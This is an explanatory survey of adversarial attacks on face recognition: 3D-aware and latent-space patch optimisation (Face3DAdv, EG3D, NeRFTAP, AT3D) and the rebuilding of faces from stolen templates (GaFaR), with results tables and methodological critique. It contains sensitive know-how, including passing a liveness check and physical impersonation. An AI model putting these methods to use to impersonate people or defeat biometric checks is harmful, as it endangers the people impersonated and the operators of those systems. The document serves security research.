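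The two versions of Face3DAdv differ in how they update the texture. Version (x) changes the pixels directly, in small steps that follow the sign of the gradient, within a limit. Version (w) follows GenAP and generates the texture t from a latent code w, so that t = G(w), where G is StyleGAN2. The gradient passes from the recogniser through the renderer to the texture, and on through the generator to the latent code.

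Importance sampling added little. With CosFace as the surrogate, it raised version (w)'s success on ArcFace under changing pitch from 39.12% to 40.06%. Over nine combinations of model and condition, the average gain was about 0.9 percentage points, and two of the nine got slightly worse. Judging by the formula, this may be because the distance between two unit vectors cannot exceed 4 and views only a few degrees apart probably have similar distances, so the sampling probabilities stay fairly equal. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) still presents importance sampling as a main feature of the method.

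### Separating pose from transfer

Yang and colleagues tested impersonation on 200 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and CelebA-HQ, apparently 100 from each. They turned each simulated face through 15 degrees in either direction, first in pitch and then in yaw, and separately moved the light from side to side. A fourth test, called the mixture, combined six pitches, six yaws and three lightings into 108 pictures per person. In all, they used 37,600 pictures.

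These are the mixture results on LFW for spectacle-shaped patches, with ArcFace as the surrogate:

| Patch | Search space | Views in the optimisation | ArcFace | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | Pixels | One photograph | 48.45% | 3.05% | 5.65% |
| EOT | Pixels | Flat transformations | 73.73% | 6.78% | 12.46% |
| GenAP | Latent | One photograph | 68.68% | 14.89% | 27.18% |
| Face3DAdv (x) | Pixels | 3D views and lighting | 80.88% | 7.73% | 15.14% |
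| Face3DAdv (w) | Latent | 3D views and lighting | 84.08% | 19.69% | 31.75% |

Version (x) searches in pixel space, as EOT does, but adds 3D views. This raised the success rate by 7 points on ArcFace but only 1 on CosFace. Version (w) keeps the 3D views and changes the search space. This added a further 3 points on ArcFace and 12 on CosFace, where the success rate more than doubled.

GenAP has one of the two ingredients and version (x) has the other. Version (x) was better on the surrogate, but GenAP was better on both unseen models. The same pattern holds on CelebA-HQ for every choice of surrogate. Each cell in the table below gives success on the surrogate, followed by average success on the other two models, again for the mixture.

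| Patch | ArcFace as surrogate | CosFace as surrogate | FaceNet as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOT | 57.9%, 9.5% | 31.8%, 16.0% | 56.9%, 6.1% |
| GenAP | 69.1%, 27.3% | 48.6%, 39.2% | 82.8%, 19.6% |
| Face3DAdv (x) | 79.7%, 13.7% | 65.4%, 27.0% | 95.9%, 13.7% |
| Face3DAdv (w) | 83.0%, 33.2% | 67.3%, 46.4% | 98.5%, 29.0% |

The separation is less sharp on CelebA-HQ than on LFW. With CosFace as the surrogate, adding 3D views to the pixel search raised transfer from 16.0% to 27.0%. GenAP also beat EOT on all three surrogates, although its optimisation included no changes of pose. So the 3D views and the latent space each helped with both problems, but the 3D views still helped more with success on the surrogate and the latent space more with transfer.

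Another comparison confirms that flat transformations are a poor test of whether a patch works when the head turns. Yang and colleagues applied random flat rotations and projective warps to patches optimised on CosFace. The test did not distinguish EOT from Face3DAdv, which succeeded on CosFace in 99% and 98% of cases respectively. Under the mixture of real 3D pose and lighting, EOT succeeded on the same model in 59.71% of cases on LFW and 31.81% on CelebA-HQ.

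Yaw alone rarely made patches fail on the surrogate. On LFW, with ArcFace as the surrogate, EOT patches still worked in 99.63% of the yaw pictures, compared with 86.58% for pitch. Pitch may be harder, but the simulator may also contribute to the gap, since about a third of the tested pitch angles lie outside the 10 degrees covered in LiftedGAN's training.

Robustness to pose did not transfer well either. On LFW, GenAP patches optimised against ArcFace fooled CosFace in 41.10% of cases when only the lighting changed, and version (w) patches did so in 47.10%. When the pose changed too, these rates fell to 14.89% and 19.69%. GenAP therefore kept about 36% of its success on CosFace and version (w) about 42%, compared with 69% and 84% on ArcFace. Success on FaceNet hardly changed between the two tests for either method, so the loss depends heavily on the target model.

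### Why the comparison is not a clean experiment

EOT, GenAP and the two versions of Face3DAdv differ in whether they optimise pixels or latent codes and whether they use flat or 3D views, but they also differ in other ways.

GenAP differs from EOT in more than the space it searches, because EOT uses random flat transformations and plain GenAP uses none. GenAP uses a stand-alone StyleGAN2, while version (w) uses the one inside LiftedGAN. The algorithm for version (x) starts with the target's photograph, which Xiao and colleagues had already found to improve transfer in pixel space. The pixel-space baselines limited each colour change to 40 levels, and GenAP has no equivalent limit.

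EOT ran for 400 steps with ten samples each, while Face3DAdv ran for 100 steps with ten samples each after the initial inversion, so a longer search does not explain Face3DAdv's lead over EOT. But version (w) also transferred best when the face was looking straight ahead, so some of its advantage over GenAP must come from something other than robustness to pose. The random views might reduce overfitting in general, as other random transformations can, or one of the differences in set-up might matter.

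The number of people also limits the precision. The mixture on LFW contains more than 10,000 pictures, but attacks on the same person with the same patch tend to succeed or fail together. With the 100 people as the sample, a success rate near 20% has a sampling error of up to 4 points. The one-point difference between EOT and version (x) on CosFace is therefore too small to interpret, but the 12-point difference between the two versions of Face3DAdv is harder to attribute to chance.

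### When the simulator is also the test

Yang and colleagues optimised the Face3DAdv patches on renderings from LiftedGAN and scored them on renderings from the same system. If LiftedGAN gets the depth of someone's nose wrong, the patch is fitted to the wrong nose and scores higher as a result. GenAP and EOT patches are made from flat photographs, so they cannot fit the simulator's errors. Fitting those errors resembles overfitting to a surrogate recogniser, with the renderer as a second surrogate. A fairer test would have scored all the patches in a different 3D simulator.

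The pose range is also narrow. Fifteen degrees is a slight turn of the head, far less than the 60 degrees at which the flat patches of Lennon and colleagues failed. LiftedGAN was trained on yaws of up to 45 degrees, so a wider test was possible. The published results provide little evidence about faces near profile, where part of a spectacle frame is hidden.

The position of the patch matters as well. Yang and colleagues compared Face3DAdv with *AdvHat* (2019), an attack that uses a patch on a hat. With CosFace as the surrogate, Face3DAdv did better on CosFace under the mixture (56.45% to 39.44%) but worse under yaw alone (81.03% to 84.50%) and lighting alone (80.00% to 89.76%). On ArcFace, neither method's hat patch exceeded 13% in any test. Yang and colleagues suggest that a hat covers too little of the important part of the face to benefit much from 3D views. With a respirator-shaped patch,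 Face3DAdv led in every test on every model.

The dodging results need more caution. With ArcFace as the surrogate, even the simple MIM patches dodged CosFace in 60.23% of the LFW yaw pictures and 85.10% of the mixture pictures. A harder range of poses should not make an attack more successful, unless the recogniser already fails on the unpatched faces. Shi and colleagues found, using ArcFace, that LiftedGAN's faces lose some of their identity as they turn, so some of these pictures might have counted as successful dodging without any patch. A rate for unpatched faces would have settled the question, but Yang and colleagues do not report one.

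### The test with five volunteers

The best check on the simulator is a test with real faces. Five volunteers wore spectacle-shaped patches, each trying to impersonate a person from LFW while reproducing chosen poses and lighting. The success rates against CosFace were:

| Patch | Pitch | Yaw | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAP | 42.43% | 53.50% | 57.70% |
| Face3DAdv | 64.62% | 69.37% | 72.40% |

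Face3DAdv led by 15 to 22 points, and pitch was again the hardest condition for both methods. These results support the simulator's ranking of the methods and suggest that LiftedGAN is not the only reason pitch is difficult.

The results do not show that the simulator predicts actual success rates. In simulation, version (w) fooled CosFace in 87% to 99% of cases when CosFace was the surrogate, and in 32% to 47% when ArcFace was. The physical rates lie between these two ranges, but Yang and colleagues do not say which surrogate or which version of Face3DAdv produced them. With only five people, one unusually easy or difficult wearer could also shift the averages considerably.

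The volunteers' pictures also went through a commercial liveness check, which is meant to reject photographs and masks. Pictures with Face3DAdv patches passed in 85.52% of cases, and those with GenAP patches in 5.11%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the 3D patch leaving the depth of the face almost unchanged. On that explanation, the result comes from the patch's physical form and isn't evidence that a search over 3D views finds patterns that liveness checks miss.

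A year later, much of the same team was more critical of the method. In *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) grouped Face3DAdv with earlier 3D patches that were either visually convincing or ineffective against black-box systems, and noted that nobody had tested it on a commercial recognition service. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) still used it as a test attack on faces rebuilt with EG3D, a later 3D-aware GAN, and Yang, Xu and colleagues published a journal version, *Face3DAdv*, in 2025.

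## How is a patch optimised in the latent space of EG3D?

EG3D is a 3D-aware GAN trained on ordinary photographs. It turns a latent code into a 3D head that can be rendered from any camera angle. Its faces are more realistic than those of LiftedGAN, the generator behind Face3DAdv, and they keep their identity better as the camera moves. *Embodied Active Defense*, from 2024, and its 2025 successor by Yang and colleagues, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, are about defending face recognition. Both used EG3D to build 3D test faces and to optimise patches against them.

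The papers focus on defence, so they describe the patch search in only a few sentences. They report one result directly relevant to view consistency. When the recogniser combined several random views of a face, patches from an ordinary latent-space search failed almost as often as pixel-space patches, while those from a search that averaged over 3D views mostly kept working.

### From a latent code to a 3D head

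Chan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Geometry-aware 3D Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained EG3D on 69,957 face photographs, without 3D scans or matched views of the same person. A separate program estimated the camera angle of each photograph, and the discriminator received that angle with the picture. When they withheld the angle, the generator produced heads as flat images on a plane. The angles could be rough, since the generator still learned accurate shapes after they added noise of three standard deviations to the estimates.

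EG3D generates a face from a list of 512 random numbers, z, and a description of a camera. *NeRF-GAN Distillation for Efficient 3D-Aware Generation with Convolutions* (2023) says the description has 25 numbers, which is consistent with 16 for the camera's position and direction and nine for its lens. A mapping network converts both inputs into a code, w. According to *Make Encoder Great Again in 3D GAN Inversion* (2023), w then enters every layer of a StyleGAN2-type network, which produces increasingly large feature maps.

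In ordinary StyleGAN2 this process ends in a colour picture. In EG3D it ends in 96 grids of 256 by 256 numbers, which the program divides into three planes of 32 grids each. The planes cross at right angles inside the scene: one faces the viewer, one lies flat, and one runs from front to back. To find out what is at a point in the scene, the program projects the point straight onto each plane, reads the 32 numbers there, and adds the three lists. A small network called the decoder turns the sum into a density σ and a list of 32 features f. In a notation close to that of *A Survey on 3D Human Avatar Modeling* (2024):

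(σ, f) = decoder(F_xy + F_xz + F_yz)

The density measures how strongly the point blocks light, and the first three features serve as its red, green and blue values. The three planes hold about 6.3 million numbers, while a 3D grid with the same resolution and number of features per point would hold 537 million.

Volume rendering then turns densities and features into a picture. For each pixel, the program sends a ray from the camera through the scene. If r(t) is the point at distance t along the ray, the pixel's features are

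F = ∫ T(t) σ(r(t)) f(r(t)) dt

T(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ σ(r(s)) ds)

T(t) is the fraction of light that travels from r(t) to the camera without being blocked, so a point contributes strongly if it is dense and nothing dense lies in front of it. Suppose a ray meets a wisp of hair with brightness 0.5 that blocks 10% of the light, then skin with brightness 0.9 that blocks 80% of what remains, then an opaque dark point with brightness 0.2. The pixel's brightness is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.73, and the skin supplies most of it.

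EG3D approximates the integral with 96 points per ray. Half are evenly spaced, and the other half are concentrated where the first half showed high density. The calculation is differentiable, so a gradient can pass from a pixel back through the planes to the latent code. Rendering produces an image of 128 by 128 pixels, which a super-resolution network of 2D convolutions enlarges to as much as 512 by 512.

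### Why the views match, and where they stop matching

The latent code w determines the three planes. The decoder receives only the features summed from them, not the viewing direction, so a freckle on the left cheek has the same density and colour for every camera. Moving the camera changes only which points each ray passes through and in what order. This consistency between views follows from EG3D's design, so the model doesn't have to learn it from data.

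As a check, Chan and colleagues rendered 128 frames around one head and gave them to a program that reconstructs 3D shapes from photographs, which recovered a dense, well-defined head. They also used ArcFace to compare pairs of random views of the same generated face. The average cosine similarity was 0.77 for EG3D and 0.58 for LiftedGAN. Some of the shortfall from 1 must come from ArcFace, whose feature vectors shift with pose even for real people. EG3D's pictures were also much closer to real photographs, with an FID of 4.7 against LiftedGAN's 29.8.

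The guarantee does not extend to the super-resolution network, which works on the rendered image rather than the scene and so can add different eyelashes from different angles. Chan and colleagues limited this problem by giving the discriminator both the final image and an enlarged copy of the raw rendering. They paired each real photograph with a blurred copy of itself, which made mismatched generated pairs easy to identify as fake. They measured the effect with software that scores how much a face is smiling. Across video frames of one unchanging head, the standard deviation of the smile score was 0.069 without the paired images and 0.054 with them.

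Camera angle and expression are also linked in the training photographs, because people who face the camera smile more often than people who look away. Chan and colleagues gave the mapping network a camera description so that EG3D could learn this link without changing a face from view to view. The description must stay fixed while the rendering camera moves, because changing it changes w and therefore the face. During training, they replaced the description with a random one at least half the time, since otherwise EG3D produced flat billboards angled towards the camera. With the camera input added and held fixed at rendering, the standard deviation fell to 0.031. A patch search in W or W+ avoids the problem of a changing description, because those codes enter the generator after the mapping network.

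EG3D was also trained on few photographs of strongly turned heads, and even fewer of heads seen from far above or below. Chan and colleagues argue that it extrapolates to such views better than earlier generators that rely heavily on 2D convolutions, but their evidence is a set of example pictures.

The views that EG3D renders can also be consistent with one another but show the wrong shape. EG3D tends to give faces sunken eye sockets, which make the eyes seem to follow the camera. It often renders spectacles as goggles, with opaque sides where there should be empty space. Both faults occur in the region that a spectacle-shaped patch covers.

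### Rebuilding a photographed face

To attack a particular person in simulation, researchers first use GAN inversion to find a latent code that generates that person's head in EG3D. Inversion is harder here than in StyleGAN because one photograph shows the head from only one angle. A code can reproduce the photograph well but give the head the wrong shape, as long as the colours hide the error from that angle.

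Chan and colleagues adjusted the code for 500 steps and then the generator's weights for another 500. *TriPlaneNet* (2023) reports that predicting the code with a trained network preserved the shape of the head better than optimising the code did. The method also predicts corrections to the three planes and encourages the head to be roughly symmetrical. *In-N-Out* (2023) adds a second set of planes for things that EG3D cannot draw.

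Both defence papers test on CelebA-3D, whose photographs come from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures. The team converted the photographs into W+ codes using an unofficial inversion program with its default settings. They rendered the heads at 112 by 112 pixels, ArcFace's input size, and left out the super-resolution network to save computation. Omitting that network also removes one source of disagreement between views, but loses fine detail.

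*Embodied Active Defense* reports a PSNR of 21.28 between the original photographs and renderings from the same viewpoint, which corresponds to a typical error of about 22 levels out of 255. The average ArcFace similarity between an original photograph and renderings from random angles was 0.577, well above the 0.24 threshold used in one of the paper's examples to accept two pictures as the same person. The papers don't report the spread around that average, so some of the heads may resemble the people photographed much less.

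Neither measure tests depth directly. The team describes the recovered geometry as surprisingly good, but a head with too long a nose could match the photograph from the front and still be recognisable from a slight angle. Depth matters for a test of view consistency because it determines how a face's appearance changes as it turns.

The accuracy of the recogniser, ArcFace, is also hard to interpret. Without any patch or defence, it was correct on 88.86% of 2,000 test pairs, but it scored between 98.39% and 98.87% in a separate test of different viewpoints in the same paper. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the lower figure applies to the pairs used for dodging, some of the successful dodges may not have needed a patch.

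### What the papers disclose about the search

Both papers define an attack on a 3D scene as a search for the patch that does best on average over camera positions. For a latent-space patch, this becomes

maximise over w the average of L(A(oₛ, G(w); s)) over s

where s is the camera's yaw and pitch, oₛ is the rendering of the wearer's unpatched face from that position, and A places the patch G(w) in the picture. L is again the attacker's objective.

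The stated settings are 150 steps of the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01 and ten samples per step. If each sample is a new camera position, the search uses 1,500 patched images. EG3D can render about 26 full-size images a second on one graphics card, so rendering them would take about a minute, excluding the time to compute gradients.

Adam adjusts the step for each number in the latent code according to the recent size of that number's gradients. A number therefore usually moves by about 0.01 per step, or at most about 1.5 over the 150 steps of the search. The pixel-space attacks in the same papers also ran for 150 steps and moved each colour value by 1.5 levels per step, so a value could change by up to 225 of 255 levels, almost the full range.

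The function A places the patch on a flat surface, such as a pair of spectacles, at known 3D coordinates. For each camera position, it uses the camera's angle, distance and lens to calculate where the corners fall in the picture, and warps the patch to fit. The patch follows the head because both have fixed positions in the same 3D space. The papers don't explain how the team chose the corner coordinates for heads of different shapes, or whether the nose or brow could hide part of the patch.

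The paper mentions only "the latent space of EG3D", which could mean Z, W or W+. W+ is a reasonable guess, since the inverted faces use it. The paper also doesn't give the starting code or the angle from which EG3D renders the patch. It mentions EG3D after short descriptions of GenAP and Face3DAdv, and it is unclear whether the team ran one or both of these attacks in EG3D.

A flat patch also makes little use of EG3D's main strength. Seen from the side, a flat picture of an eyebrow gets narrower whatever 3D shape the generator gave the eyebrow, so an ordinary StyleGAN2 could supply the picture equally well. This set-up needs EG3D for the views of the wearer's face, while the patch's consistent appearance comes from the projection.

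The alternative would be to render a second, generated head from the same camera position as the wearer's and cut the patch from that rendering. The patch would then have relief, and EG3D's design would keep it consistent across views. But the search would also have to handle changes in shape. Face3DAdv originally kept the wearer's shape fixed and changed only the texture, which LiftedGAN stores separately. In EG3D, density and colour come from the same planes, so a change to w that darkens an eyebrow may also move it.

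Keeping the early layers of W+ fixed would reduce this problem but not remove it. When Chan and colleagues combined the codes of two faces, layers 0 to 6 determined most of the shape, while layers 7 to 13 mainly controlled colour but still affected the shape of the eyes and hair. The defence papers don't discuss whether their search could change geometry, though this hardly matters for a flat patch.

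### Is this latent space small?

In EG3D, the choice of latent space determines whether latent-space optimisation is a search in fewer dimensions, as researchers often describe it. A patch covering 8% of a 112 × 112 pixel image occupies about 1,003 pixels, each with three colour values, or about 3,010 values. EG3D's main network has 14 layers that take a code, so *In-N-Out* gives the size of its layer-by-layer code as 14 × 512, or 7,168 values.

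| What the search adjusts | Numbers | Compared with the patch's colour values |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values of the patch | 3,010 | 1 |
| Z or W | 512 | 0.17 |
| W+ | 7,168 | 2.4 |
| The three planes themselves | 6,291,456 | about 2,090 |

W+ therefore has more dimensions than the space of patches at this size. The patch would have to cover 19% of the picture to have as many colour values as W+ has numbers. The number of colour values in the patch is approximate, because the team may have stored the patch at a higher resolution before projecting it.

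Having more numbers than pixels does not mean that the search can easily reach every pattern. The two-pixel generator from the first section shows why. Give it a second input number, so that

G(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ + 0.1w₂, w₁ − 0.1w₂)

Two numbers now control two pixels, and every pair of brightness values has a code. For the same pixel gradient as before, (3, −1), the latent gradient is 3 − 1 = 2 for w₁ and 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 for w₂. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ rises by 0.2 and w₂ by 0.04, so the pixels rise by 0.204 and 0.196. They end up 0.008 apart, compared with 0.4 after the direct pixel step.

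Adam would reduce this imbalance because its first step changes both numbers by the same amount. If both rise by 0.1, the pixels still differ by only 0.02. Making the pixels very unequal requires a large w₂, which a short search may never reach.

The same applies to W+ on a larger scale. The patch is restricted by how readily the generator draws a pattern, and the length of the code is a poor guide to that. In the GenAP experiments, patches from the car generator transferred poorly, which fits this view. The length still matters to an attacker without gradients. Searching the 512 numbers of W would save effort, but searching the 7,168 of W+ would not, judging by the count alone.

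### Success from one view and from several

Nearly every method worked against an undefended ArcFace model in the white-box setting. Both papers report a more informative test, in which the recogniser received several views from randomly chosen camera positions. The table shows impersonation rates on 100 pairs of people for patches covering 8% of the picture. The figures for several views are averages over five runs.

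| Patch | Search space | 3D views in the search | Undefended | Several random views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | Pixels | No | 100% | 4.17% |
| EOT | Pixels | No | 100% | 5.05% |
| GenAP | Latent | No | 99% | 8.33% |
| Face3DAdv | Latent | Yes | 98% | 76.77% |

GenAP and Face3DAdv both searched a latent space, but GenAP's success fell sharply as the camera moved, as did that of the pixel-space methods. Using a face generator was therefore not enough to keep a patch working as the view changed. GenAP's lead of three to four points over the pixel-space methods is too small to interpret, since the results varied by one to two points between runs and there were only 100 pairs.

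The papers call the defence in the last column a multi-view ensemble, but don't state how it combined the views. Averaging the similarity scores would explain the result. Suppose the threshold is 0.24. A patch that raises the similarity to the target to 0.6 from the front but leaves it at zero from three other angles has an average of 0.15, so the attack fails. A patch that produces a similarity of only 0.35 from all four angles succeeds.

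Face3DAdv's success rate without a defence is uncertain. The main results in both papers list 98% for dodging and 89% for impersonation, but their tests of different patch sizes swap these figures. The ablation also uses 98% for impersonation. Either way, Face3DAdv kept most of its success when the recogniser combined views.

*Embodied Active Defense* separately tested Face3DAdv against the undefended recogniser with the head turned by up to 15 degrees. Impersonation succeeded in 94.74% of cases when only yaw changed, 91.95% when only pitch changed, and 88.35% when both did. The last figure is slightly higher than the latent version's result on ArcFace in the LiftedGAN simulator, though the two tests used different faces and patches.

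The ablation lacks a pixel-space patch optimised over 3D views, so it shows that the views mattered but not that the latent space added anything. In the LiftedGAN experiments, the pixel-space version of Face3DAdv was only about three points behind the latent version on the surrogate, so a pixel-space patch might have worked here too. The ablation also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the views if the team ran Face3DAdv in EG3D and GenAP in StyleGAN2, because the two methods then differed in their generator as well.

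Random views are a weak defence against such patches. The full defence in *Embodied Active Defense*, which is trained to choose its viewpoints, reduced Face3DAdv's impersonation rate to 7.21%.

Optimising over views did not make the patches transfer reliably. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* tested Face3DAdv patches made on two surrogate models against an undefended ArcFace model. One surrogate was a smaller network trained with the CosFace objective. The other had the same design as the target but was trained with the ordinary softmax objective, without the angular penalty that ArcFace adds.

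| Share of picture covered | Impersonation, CosFace surrogate | Impersonation, softmax surrogate | Dodging, CosFace surrogate | Dodging, softmax surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 28% | 23% | 44% | 35% |
| 10% | 41% | 36% | 53% | 43% |
| 12% | 55% | 45% | 68% | 61% |

Making the patch 50% larger roughly doubled the impersonation rate. The smaller network was the better surrogate in all six comparisons, which may mean that a similar training objective matters more than a similar design. The evidence is weak because each comparison used only 100 pairs and the differences were only 5 to 10 points.

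### One generator on both sides of the test

EG3D generated the wearers' heads and the camera views for both the search and the test, and probably at least some of the patches. As in the LiftedGAN tests, this favours Face3DAdv, because its patches could exploit the simulator's errors, such as a sunken eye socket. But the bias would have to be very large to explain the whole difference between 8.33% and 76.77%.

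The simulation also varied less than a real scene would. Only the camera's yaw and pitch changed, so its distance stayed constant and the head did not tilt sideways. EG3D has no separate control for lighting, whereas the original Face3DAdv experiments varied the light along with the pose. If the camera's rotation limits are in radians, they allowed about 20 degrees to either side and 14 degrees up or down. The test therefore gives no evidence about faces near profile, where EG3D is least reliable.

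Neither paper reports a test with printed patches on real faces. Both also test object detectors, using an EG3D model trained on cars and the CARLA driving simulator, but those tests are simulated too, and their patches don't come from EG3D's latent space. The five volunteers in the earlier Face3DAdv study wore patches developed with LiftedGAN, so their results don't establish how well a patch from EG3D would work on a person. A better test would be to optimise the patch on EG3D's version of a face, then photograph the real person wearing it from the same angles.

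## How else have 3D face models been used in attacks?

In most latent-space experiments so far, the face generator produced the patch. A 3D face model can also render extra views of the people involved, turn a feature vector stolen from a database back into a whole face, or define a set of face shapes that an attacker can search for something to 3D-print. Some of these methods, most of them from 2023, beat pixel-space patches on unseen models by wide margins. Much of the lead often comes from parts of the method other than the 3D model, such as starting the search from the target's own face.

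### New views of the attacker and the target

An attacker who wants to impersonate someone can usually find a photograph of them, but the recognition system compares the attacker with a different photograph, taken at enrolment. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *NeRFTAP* that earlier research had mostly ignored this difference. In their opening example, they used the commercial service Tencent to score patched faces against both photographs. A pixel-space patch scored 34.23 against the photograph the attacker had and 27.49 against the enrolment photograph, while their own patch scored 60.50 and 61.15.

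NeRFTAP uses EG3D to invent the missing photographs. Liu and colleagues first inverted the attacker and the target into EG3D. At each step of the patch search, the program renders both people in new poses. A separate network estimates a 3D mesh from the attacker's rendering, and the program wraps the patch around this mesh. If a is the feature vector of the patched attacker, b that of the target's real photograph and b′ that of the target's new view, the search minimises

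1 − ½[cos(a, b) + cos(a, b′)]

The patch therefore has to match the target in general and not just in one picture.

The program draws the new poses from within 15 degrees of the original, favouring the extremes. With the published settings, about two thirds of the draws shift the pose by more than 12 degrees. This serves much the same purpose as importance sampling in Face3DAdv, but the preference for difficult views is fixed in advance.

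NeRFTAP generates the patch with a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another, rather than with EG3D. The U-Net takes the target's UV map, a flat image in which each pixel corresponds to a fixed point on the face, and outputs the patch as another UV map. The search adjusts the U-Net's weights, so NeRFTAP has more in common with the spectacles generator of Sharif and colleagues than with GenAP. A style loss keeps the patch's texture close to that of the target's skin. It compares how strongly pairs of image features occur together within the mask, which captures texture but ignores where each feature lies.

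Liu and colleagues tested ten attackers against 160 video frames of their targets, taken from eight scenes on YouTube. The results below are for a patch over the eyes and nose, with ArcFace as the surrogate.

| Patch | CosFace | MobileFace | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP-UV | 10.69% | 23.38% | 23.88% |
| RSTAM-UV | 23.62% | 45.81% | 48.75% |
| NeRFTAP | 60.87% | 70.25% | 77.43% |

TAP-UV is the pixel-space method of Xiao and colleagues, with the patch wrapped around the face. RSTAM-UV is an earlier method from Liu's group that optimises the patch under random 2D rotations, shifts and changes of size. The table shows a large gain over these two pixel-space methods, but it gives no comparison with a latent-space patch because Liu and colleagues did not test GenAP.

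NeRFTAP beat both methods on every unseen model, for three surrogates and three patch shapes, though sometimes only narrowly. With a respirator-shaped patch and ArcFace as the surrogate, it fooled CosFace in 9.31% of cases, compared with 7.44% for RSTAM-UV. Each figure comes from 1,600 comparisons, but these cover only 80 pairings of an attacker with a scene, and frames from the same scene probably tend to succeed or fail together.

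An ablation suggests that EG3D accounts for only part of the gain. Liu and colleagues removed the EG3D views, the style loss and the random flat transformations one at a time. Each removal cut success on CosFace from 60.87% to between 39% and 46%. Removing the EG3D views therefore lowered success by 15 to 22 points, but the method would still have led RSTAM-UV by at least 15 points. Part of that remaining lead may come from the U-Net, which they kept in every version. The attackers' photographs also came from FFHQ, which was used to train EG3D, so EG3D may have reproduced them unusually well. All these tests were digital.

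### Rebuilding a face from a stored template

A recognition system stores a feature vector, or template, for each enrolled person. In *Template Inversion Attack against Face Recognition Systems using 3D Face Reconstruction*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023) studied what an attacker could do with a stolen template but no photograph. Their method, GaFaR, trains a small network to turn the template into an EG3D latent code, which EG3D renders as a head. Unlike an adversarial patch, the result covers the whole face, and it works because the rebuilt face resembles the enrolled person, at least as the recogniser measures it.

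They trained the mapping network on faces generated by EG3D and on real photographs. The generated faces had known latent codes, so the network could be trained to reproduce them. Real photographs have no known code, so they added a critic, which is like a GAN's discriminator but works on latent codes. It learns to distinguish the codes EG3D normally uses from those the mapping network produces.

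The ablation below shows how much the critic affects the share of rebuilt faces that ArcFace accepted as the enrolled person. The templates came from LFW, and the threshold would accept one stranger in a thousand.

| Training | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Generated faces and real photographs, with critic | 79.84% |
| Generated faces only | 69.47% |
| Real photographs only, with critic | 45.76% |
| Real photographs only, without critic | 0.15% |

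Without the critic, the network produced codes outside the range EG3D had learned, and the pictures stopped looking like faces. The BigGAN searches in the detector experiments drifted in the same way, but a patch only has to shift a feature vector, so it can work without looking realistic. This attack has to reconstruct a face, so the drift made it fail.

Because the result is a 3D head, the attacker can also choose its viewing angle. GaFaR renders the head from 121 angles, up to 45 degrees to either side and 30 degrees up or down, and keeps the view whose feature vector is closest to the stolen template. This probably helps because a template retains some information about the pose in the enrolment photograph. An attacker who knows the recogniser's parameters can adjust the angle by gradient steps instead, which raised acceptance by ArcFace from 79.84% to 84.25%.

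In the black-box tests, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel could query the recogniser that produced the template but had to train GaFaR with another model's gradients. The table compares GaFaR with an earlier method by Vendrow and Vendrow, which searches StyleGAN2's latent space for a face that matches the template. MOBIO is a collection of pictures taken with mobile devices.

| Template from, test set | StyleGAN2 search | GaFaR, front view | GaFaR, best view |
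|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, LFW | 57.70% | 51.78% | 61.56% |
| ArcFace, MOBIO | 29.05% | 47.62% | 64.76% |
| ElasticFace, LFW | 53.03% | 74.54% | 78.67% |
| ElasticFace, MOBIO | 43.81% | 84.76% | 86.62% |

Choosing the viewing angle helped GaFaR in all four cases, by 2 to 17 points. The paper says that even GaFaR's front views beat all earlier methods, but the StyleGAN2 search did better than those front views on ArcFace templates from LFW. GaFaR did better there only when the angle was also chosen.

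A face rebuilt from a leaked template can also fool systems other than the one that leaked it. In *Comprehensive Vulnerability Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems to Template Inversion Attacks* (2023), the same two researchers rebuilt faces from ArcFace templates with full knowledge of ArcFace. On LFW, ArcFace accepted 84.43% of these faces, ElasticFace 70.37% and RepVGG 21.39%. The researchers conclude that more accurate recognisers are generally more vulnerable. Part of the reason may be that less accurate recognisers also reject more genuine pairs at the same threshold. RepVGG accepted only 58.07% of genuine pairs, but it accepted an even smaller share of the rebuilt faces, so this can't be the whole explanation.

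Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel then showed the rebuilt faces to three phone cameras, either on a tablet or on paper. When they adjusted the angle by gradient steps, ArcFace accepted 82% to 86% of the MOBIO faces, compared with 89.52% when they fed the image files straight into the recogniser. Using a camera therefore made the attack only slightly less successful, though a liveness check would be a further obstacle. GaFaR also failed more visibly on dark-skinned and old people, which they attribute to possible biases in the data behind all three models (the recogniser, EG3D and their own network).

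### Searching a morphable model

A year after Face3DAdv, Yang and colleagues replaced the neural generator with a 3D morphable model. This is a much older kind of face model, which describes every face as an average face plus a weighted sum of standard variations:

shape = average shape + B_id α + B_exp β

texture = average texture + B_tex τ

Each column of B_id is one way in which people's face shapes differ, each column of B_exp is a change of expression, and each column of B_tex is a pattern of skin colour. The weights α, β and τ contain 80, 64 and 80 numbers respectively. The AT3D method searches over the values of these 224 numbers for a piece of a face that an attacker could 3D-print and wear.

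The alternative is to move and recolour each of the mesh's thousands of points separately. Yang and colleagues found that this search produced rough surfaces, with stray points and parts that passed through one another. A morphable model prevents this in the same way as a latent space, by limiting the search to changes the model can produce. Its shape and texture are linear in its weights, so the same changes are available throughout the search, whereas in StyleGAN or EG3D the available changes vary as the search moves.

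The table gives impersonation rates on 400 pairs from CelebA-HQ, with ArcFace as the surrogate. The last column is for a commercial service that the paper doesn't identify.

| Region and search | ArcFace | CosFace | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes, pixels with EOT | 99.00% | 34.50% | 16.25% |
| Eyes, mesh points | 63.25% | 37.75% | 28.00% |
| Eyes, model weights | 96.50% | 59.00% | 53.75% |
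| Eyes and nose, pixels with EOT | 99.50% | 73.75% | 36.25% |
| Eyes and nose, mesh points | 96.75% | 83.50% | 75.00% |
| Eyes and nose, model weights | 100.00% | 82.00% | 87.00% |

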